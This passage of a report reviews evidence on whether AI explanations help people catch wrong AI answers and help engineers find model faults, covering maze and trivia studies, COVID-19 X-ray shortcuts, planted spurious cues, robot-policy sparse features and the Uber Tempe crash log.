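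Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. On 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the path as without it. On 50 × 50 mazes, where finding the exit without help was much harder, people accepted wrong answers less often when they saw the path. The researchers had expected a benefit on the 25 × 25 mazes too, so the account did not predict exactly where the effect would begin.

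Other versions of the experiment changed the remaining terms in the formula. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. For example, a highlighted path takes less effort to check than written directions ("left, up, right, up"). People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money.

This is good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the maze is close to an ideal case. Anyone who sees a path cross a wall knows that the path is wrong, whereas a saliency map of a chest X-ray contains no such obvious sign of error. The clinician who saw a heatmap over bone had to work out what bone density had to do with pneumonia, so checking took a lot of effort and was unlikely to succeed.

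### Evidence about the case

The maze explanations had a property that Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld call verifiability. In Mishra and colleagues' summary, Fok and Weld argue that transparency is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject an answer. An account of how the system reached its answer may not allow that. The explanations in Mishra and colleagues' experiment on used-car prices described the AI's reasoning but added no facts about the car.

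Their experiment also shows that a display can reassure people without good reason. When the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. People treated the agreement as confirmation, although the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference to the share rejected (46.2% against 46.7%), so people did not treat the conflict as a warning.

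Links to sources let people check an AI's answer against something outside it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a language model that was right half the time. The last two columns of the table show overall accuracy calculated for that model and for one that was right 90% of the time, assuming people behaved the same way.

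| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct overall, model right 50% | Correct overall, model right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People accepted wrong answers so readily because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, whereas sources helped them tell the two apart. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose sources alone for the weaker model and add explanations for the stronger one, even though people would then accept more of its wrong answers.

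Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. This difference may arise because careful people are more likely to open sources. The researchers had confirmed that the sources were real and relevant, but invented or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look better supported.

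Opening a link takes effort, so more people should read the evidence if it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, and could open two documents beside each verdict. Overall, 64% opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% among people who got no written explanation and 55–57% among those who did, so explanations partly replaced reading the evidence.

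The people given explanations read less, but they did not clearly make worse decisions. They used wrong verdicts 32.1% or 39.5% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 35.5% for people given no explanation, and these differences could be due to chance. Everyone had access to the documents, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the documents helped. To turn down a verdict, people only had to ask for more research, which is easier than finding the right answer.

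### Contradictions and quoted clues

People can also catch an error when the explanation contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself like this, and 83.3% when it was consistent.

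Without any explanation, they accepted about 73%, so the contradictions mostly undid the harm that explanations caused. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions. Those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. Contradictions will become a less useful warning if models learn to write more consistent explanations without making fewer errors.

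Evidence from experts is more encouraging. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, each team chose an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have scored 59.4%, and picking the right one whenever either was right would have scored 77.6%. The teams did better than this perfect selection, partly because they sometimes found a right answer that neither they nor the AI had given at first.

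Players made 12% more justified switches to the AI's answer when its explanation cited specific clues from the question. They were also drawn to quotations and to wording that resembled the question, though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. The explanations were not randomly assigned, and AI systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways, so citing clues may not have caused the 12% difference.

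### Making people think first

Designers can also require people to think before they accept advice, for example by having them give their own answer before seeing the AI's or wait before an explanation appears. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Unlike better explanations, it makes people spend the time whether or not checking seems worthwhile.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several forcing steps in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the steps made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

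The burden also applies to every case, including the many the AI gets right. A 10-second pause on each of 100 cases takes almost 17 minutes. If the AI is wrong in five of them, about 16 of those minutes are spent on cases with no error.

To reduce this burden, *Adjust for Trust* tests intervening only when people trust the AI too much or too little. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower.

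When trust was above 8, the researchers showed reasons the AI's answer might be wrong. This cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10–23% and raised final accuracy by 8–20% in the high-trust cases where person and AI disagreed. When trust was below 5, they showed reasons supporting the AI's answer, which cut rejection of right answers by 13–31%. Showing either kind of explanation every time helped less and sometimes did harm. A 10-second pause after the AI's answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high.

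These gains are some of the largest in the field, but each version had only 20 or 30 participants. People also had to wait 15 seconds when they saw supporting reasons, so the wait may have caused part of that gain. The researchers could not predict trust accurately from behavior alone, so a real system would have to keep asking people for ratings, which would burden them.

Deciding first can also make people stick to their mistakes. In the trivia tournament, when one AI agreed with a team's wrong first answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. But in the experiments on apartment prices, estimating first removed the harm caused by a transparent model. Deciding first probably helps most when people have relevant knowledge that the advice would otherwise distract them from using.

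### Confidence scores and handing over

A confidence score is quicker to read than an explanation and can vary from case to case. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people judged whether someone earned more than $80,000. Most of them had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
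| Answer and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Answer and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Answer and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. This fits the formula, because a single accuracy figure gives the same p for every case, while the other two displays show where checking is most worthwhile.

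The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was suitably unsure in half of its errors and overconfident in the other half. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw either of the better displays accepted fewer of the errors marked as uncertain but more of the overconfident ones. A good explanation might reveal an error that the AI makes confidently, but a confidence score can't. Scores from different systems also may not be comparable. When the trivia teams and their AI partners disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher AI confidence was little better than chance.

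Software can use confidence more directly by deciding the clear cases itself and handing the uncertain ones to a person. Researchers call this deferral. Bansal and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of its effect, though they did not test it. Of the 50 beer reviews, the AI got 24 right out of the 25 on which it was most confident, and 18 right out of the other 25. If the AI decided the first 25 alone and a person judged the rest unaided, with the 82% accuracy that people had on all the reviews, about 44.5 of the 50 decisions would be correct, or 89%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were equally accurate, but they had to judge all 50 reviews instead of 25.

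The estimate is probably optimistic, since people may also find the reviews on which the AI has low confidence harder. Nobody would check the one error the AI made with high confidence, which matters little for a beer review but could matter a great deal for a medical scan. The person who takes over can also be wrong, as the remote agent in the Austin school-bus case was.

The trivia teams made a related choice when they decided in advance whether an AI partner could answer by itself. Eight of the nine teams gained points by switching partners off, and they achieved 79% of the largest possible gain. But only 9% of these decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost points. People can learn when to stop delegating, but they may need to see several errors first.

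### Four conditions

These results suggest four conditions under which an explanation is likely to help someone catch an error. None of the experiments tested these conditions in a working hospital, vehicle or robot.

| Condition | Main support | Tested in real operation? |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation gives evidence that can show the answer to be wrong | Paths in mazes, links to sources | No (trivia tournaments come closest) |
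| Checking the evidence is much easier than doing the task | Large mazes compared with small ones | No |
| The explanation does not make people expect fewer errors than there are | Used-car verdicts, arguments against the AI's answer when trust is high | No |
| People have the time and a reason to check | Higher pay for correct answers, forced pauses | No |

Heatmaps left physicians' diagnoses unchanged in a working emergency department, but heatmaps meet the first two conditions poorly. The result is therefore weak evidence about explanations that meet them.

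Real work also differs from these experiments in ways that probably make people less likely to check the AI. The AI was wrong in 16% to 50% of cases in most of the experiments, and participants often learned the right answer immediately. A radiologist may see far fewer errors and wait months to learn about one. To test checking under working conditions, a hospital could show checkable evidence with a random half of an AI's recommendations, record how often clinicians open it, and have specialists review a sample of cases from each half.

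## Whether explanations help engineers find and repair faults

Unlike most operators, engineers have time to test an explanation before they act on it. The pneumonia researchers found the fault in their model by reading the model directly, but engineers with an opaque model have to rely on post-hoc explanations or records of what the system did.

Showing that an explanation made a system more reliable takes four steps. The explanation suggests a fault, an experiment confirms it, engineers change the system, and a test on new data shows fewer errors. Some of the best-known cases include only the first two steps.

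### Horses and source tags

A model shows what researchers call "Clever Hans" behavior when it succeeds by using an irrelevant cue. The name comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see their faces.

The standard example is a classifier that recognized horse pictures by a copyright tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared it with a neural network on 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate on test pictures, but the network's saliency map marked the horse and rider, while the classifier's marked a corner that contained the tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened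 the classifier's "horse" output but barely affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Looking at maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote software that makes a map for every picture in a category and groups similar maps for a person to review. For horses, it found four groups: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, a tag in portrait-format pictures, and a tag in landscape-format pictures.

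The grouping also exposed a fault in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 categories. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges. For airplanes, this usually produced a plain blue border, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an airplane. Padding the pictures differently strongly affected its output.

Both cases stop at the second step. The experiments confirmed that the models used the tag and the border, but Lapuschkin and colleagues did not test repaired versions. Still, ordinary error analysis would probably have missed the tag, because engineers look through the cases a model got wrong, and the tag helped the classifier get pictures right.

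### COVID-19 models at new hospitals

The most complete medical case comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many teams trained models to detect the disease on chest X-rays. They often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. A model could then tell the two groups apart by any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering.

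In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt models of this kind from two datasets. The first combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a US hospital. The second came entirely from one region of Spain, but its positive X-rays were from several hospitals and its negative ones from a single hospital. The table shows each model's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

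| Training data | New X-rays from the same sources | X-rays from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital and publications | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The models lost about half or more of their advantage over chance when they were tested on X-rays from other hospitals. This test revealed a serious problem without requiring any explanations.

Explanations helped researchers find out what a model was using to classify X-rays. Saliency maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, image corners and the patient's shoulders. The researchers also trained a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and it frequently changed the letters and the image borders.

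They confirmed by editing X-rays that the model used these clues. In one example, they took the side marker from a positive X-ray and put it on a negative one, and the model's estimate of the chance that the patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the estimate.

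The researchers cropped the X-rays to remove most of the lettering and retrained the models, but accuracy at other hospitals did not improve. They suspect the models switched to other cues, such as the position of the shoulder blades. Using a different type of network didn't help either.

The researchers got better results by training a model on positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the Spanish model, but its AUC on the US and publication X-rays was 0.80, compared with the Spanish model's 0.70. Joseph Janizek told Physics World, for *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that changing the data had "a very sizable impact", unlike changing the design of the network.

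This case therefore completes all four steps, but it's unclear how much the explanations contributed to the repair that worked. The repair that followed most directly from the saliency maps failed. An engineer who knew that the model failed at other hospitals, and that its positive and negative images came from different places, could have decided to collect better data without seeing the maps.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that explanations are still necessary because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. More men than women tested positive in both datasets, so a model that partly guessed a patient's sex would gain some accuracy on both, though the pattern might not hold elsewhere. This is a good reason not to rely on a single outside test. But saliency maps don't help much with this kind of shortcut, because signs of a patient's sex are spread across the whole X-ray. The researchers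 had to think of the possibility themselves and check whether the same type of network could learn to predict sex. It could, so the shortcut was available, but this doesn't show that the COVID-19 models used it.

Once someone suspects a shortcut, a simple comparison of subgroups can test it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) examined models that detect a collapsed lung. On two large X-ray collections, performance fell when the researchers left out images with chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A model that relies on drains is least useful for undiagnosed patients. The comparison did not require an explanation of the model, but someone had to know that drains might matter.

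### Faults that researchers planted

Researchers can't tell from success stories how often explanations fail to reveal a fault, so to measure this they have to create models with known faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with pictures of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. They also planted a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

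They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the matching category. In a sound model, the share was below 10%. They then compared explanations of the two kinds of model, using saliency maps, a method that measures how much an output depends on a user-chosen concept, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced an output.

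| Situation | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer knows which cue to look for | Whether explanations of a faulty model point to it | Saliency maps and concept scores could detect tags and stripes but were less effective for blur |
| The engineer doesn't know about the cue and sees only images without it | Whether explanations of faulty and sound models differ | No method could reliably detect the fault |
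| The image contains the cue but the model ignores it | Whether explanations wrongly blame the cue | Saliency methods were prone to this |

The last result matters because an engineer could waste time repairing a fault that doesn't exist. Deleting the tag and running the model again would expose the mistake.

The researchers also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's outputs, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, about possible irrelevant cues. No explanation helped the participants who were not told to detect the fault. Among those who were told, only the concept method helped, and only when the cues were visible.

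This is the strongest evidence against using explanations to discover unknown faults. But nobody in the experiment went on to repair a model, and specialists investigating a system they had built might have looked harder than these participants did.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study led by Julius Adebayo, found that in some settings a model's saliency maps for images unlike its training data resembled the maps from a model trained on that kind of image. An engineer who judged the maps only by eye could miss that the model was handling unfamiliar images. The study also found that some methods could detect a planted cue, but Adebayo and colleagues point out that they already knew what the cue was.

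*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be effective. It proposes a way to compare them when the cue is unknown.

Nobody had known about the tag in the horse example, but the people who found it were looking at maps of pictures that contained it. Adebayo and colleagues tested unknown faults on images without the planted cue, so the maps had no cue to mark, and the two results may not conflict. Engineers are therefore more likely to discover a fault if they examine explanations across the whole training set, as the grouping software does. That may work for a tag in a corner, but a blurred background would probably be harder to recognize, even in a large group of maps.

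Engineers are also less likely to come across a fault when it affects fewer images. With a tag on a fifth of the horse pictures, an engineer who looked at ten at random would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If a cue appears in only one picture in 100, looking at 50 gives a 39% chance. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) criticizes experiments that show people only examples containing the fault, because engineers at work first have to find those examples.

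### Features inside robot models

Saliency maps relate a model's output to its input. Researchers can also look for faults in the model's internal activity, which is especially appealing for robots because different errors can lead to similar failed grasps. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, the model may have estimated the bowl's position incorrectly or started to close the gripper too early.

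At each step, a layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents more quantities than the layer has numbers, and each number mixes parts of several quantities. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rebuilds each list of activations, x, from a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at a time:

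x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, b is a constant, uᵢ is the pattern that belongs to feature i, and αᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalizes the use of many features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. If this works well, one feature might be active only when the gripper is about to close. Researchers can test that feature's influence by steering: they hold it at a high value while the robot runs and watch what the robot does.

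Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used this approach on three vision-language-action models in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. Their software named a feature, such as "bowl grasped", only if the name was correct at least 90% of the times the feature was active, and it rechecked this on attempts it had not used to choose the name.

Steering showed that many of the features influence movement. In OpenVLA, 12 of the 14 motion features worked as named, each raising the share of movements in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In another model, π0.5, features moved the arm along the named axis but in the wrong direction. Holding the feature for one direction at a high value cut movements in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues consider the feature's name valid because the feature tracks the decision, but an engineer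 who turned it up to correct the robot would have made the error worse.

The researchers then built a monitor that raises an alarm when the named features behave differently than in successful attempts. The alarm score is a weighted sum, so the software can list which features contributed most. They compared it with a monitor that used all the activations without naming anything. On simulated tasks with π0.5, the named-feature monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for the other monitor. On a physical robot, the main versions of both monitors did no better than expected by chance. The researchers attribute this to operators stopping the robot soon after something went wrong, which left little of each failure to analyze.

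The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. A language model used the active features to write short diagnoses, which identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and 3 of 8 on the physical robot. A simple rule that used the same record was right about as often. The diagnoses mostly reported the features accurately, so the main problem was that these features didn't distinguish between some types of failure. An engineer who followed the OpenVLA diagnoses would look for the wrong problem about two-thirds of the time.

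This case only partly completes the second step. Steering confirms that a feature can move the arm, but not that the feature caused a particular failure. The method also doesn't help the robot recover, so it can't have improved task success.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) goes further by changing a model and testing it again. Each of its features is a small group of numbers instead of a single one, which suits quantities such as a position in space. In one experiment, researchers told a robot to pick up one object, such as an apple, and used steering to redirect it to another, such as a banana. The robot reached for the second object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 93% of them, compared with 75% for features from a sparse autoencoder. This control is impressive, but the robot succeeded in this experiment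 by doing something other than what it was told.

Another experiment traced a behavior back to the training data. One feature was active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp. The researchers found the moments in the training recordings when it was strongly active, about 1.4% of the data, and retrained the model with those moments ignored. They then closed the robot's gripper by hand before it could grasp anything and timed how long it took to reopen. The table compares this with other ways of choosing which data to ignore.

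| Data ignored in training | Average time to reopen the gripper | Ordinary tasks completed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 seconds | 18 |
| Chosen at random | 4.3 seconds | 20 |
| Chosen by estimated influence on the behavior | 5.7 seconds | 20 |
| Chosen by the feature | 12.9 seconds | 20 |

The paper's text gives different times, a rise from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds, but with either set of figures the feature clearly identified data from which the robot had learned to recover. Although the researchers removed a useful habit here, the same method might help an engineer remove a harmful one. Task success rose from 90% to 100%, but ignoring random data had the same effect, and with 20 trials the difference could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that engineers can use internal features to change a robot's behavior, but not that doing so makes the robot more successful.

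The closest result for driving is in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, which steers Alpamayo 1.5. Its method corrects the model while it is running but doesn't identify a fault for an engineer to repair.

### The log of the Uber crash

Engineers can also find faults by reading a record of what a system did. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the car classified her and predicted her path.

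| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
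| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but it did not predict that she would cross its path. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, even though she had been walking steadily across the road. The software also did not consider that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

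The car did not recognize the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, the software was also designed to hold back for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. By then it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it planned only a gradual slowdown.

Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this log contains the classifications and predictions that the car's own software used, not estimates of them made afterward with a second model. Investigators could compare the log with the design and see why the predicted path kept resetting. But the log doesn't show why the perception module mistook the woman for a vehicle and then a bicycle. A saliency map might have given a clue, though it would not have revealed that the software was discarding her earlier positions. An end-to-end driving network may not produce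 such a log.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. It removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe. It also stopped turning off Volvo's own emergency braking when the car was driving itself.

Uber then simulated the crash with newer software. The simulated car recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross its path, and braked in time to avoid her. This case completes the first three steps but only part of the fourth, because the simulation repeated a known crash instead of testing new ones. The newer software included several changes, so the result doesn't show how much the preserved tracking history contributed. Uber also reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms after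 it removed the delay, but by then it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

Ordinary testing could have exposed the problem before anyone died. A simulation of a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk would have shown that the car failed to predict the pedestrian's path, and the log would then have helped engineers see why.

The investigation also found faults beyond the software. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person in each car and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the person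 in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.
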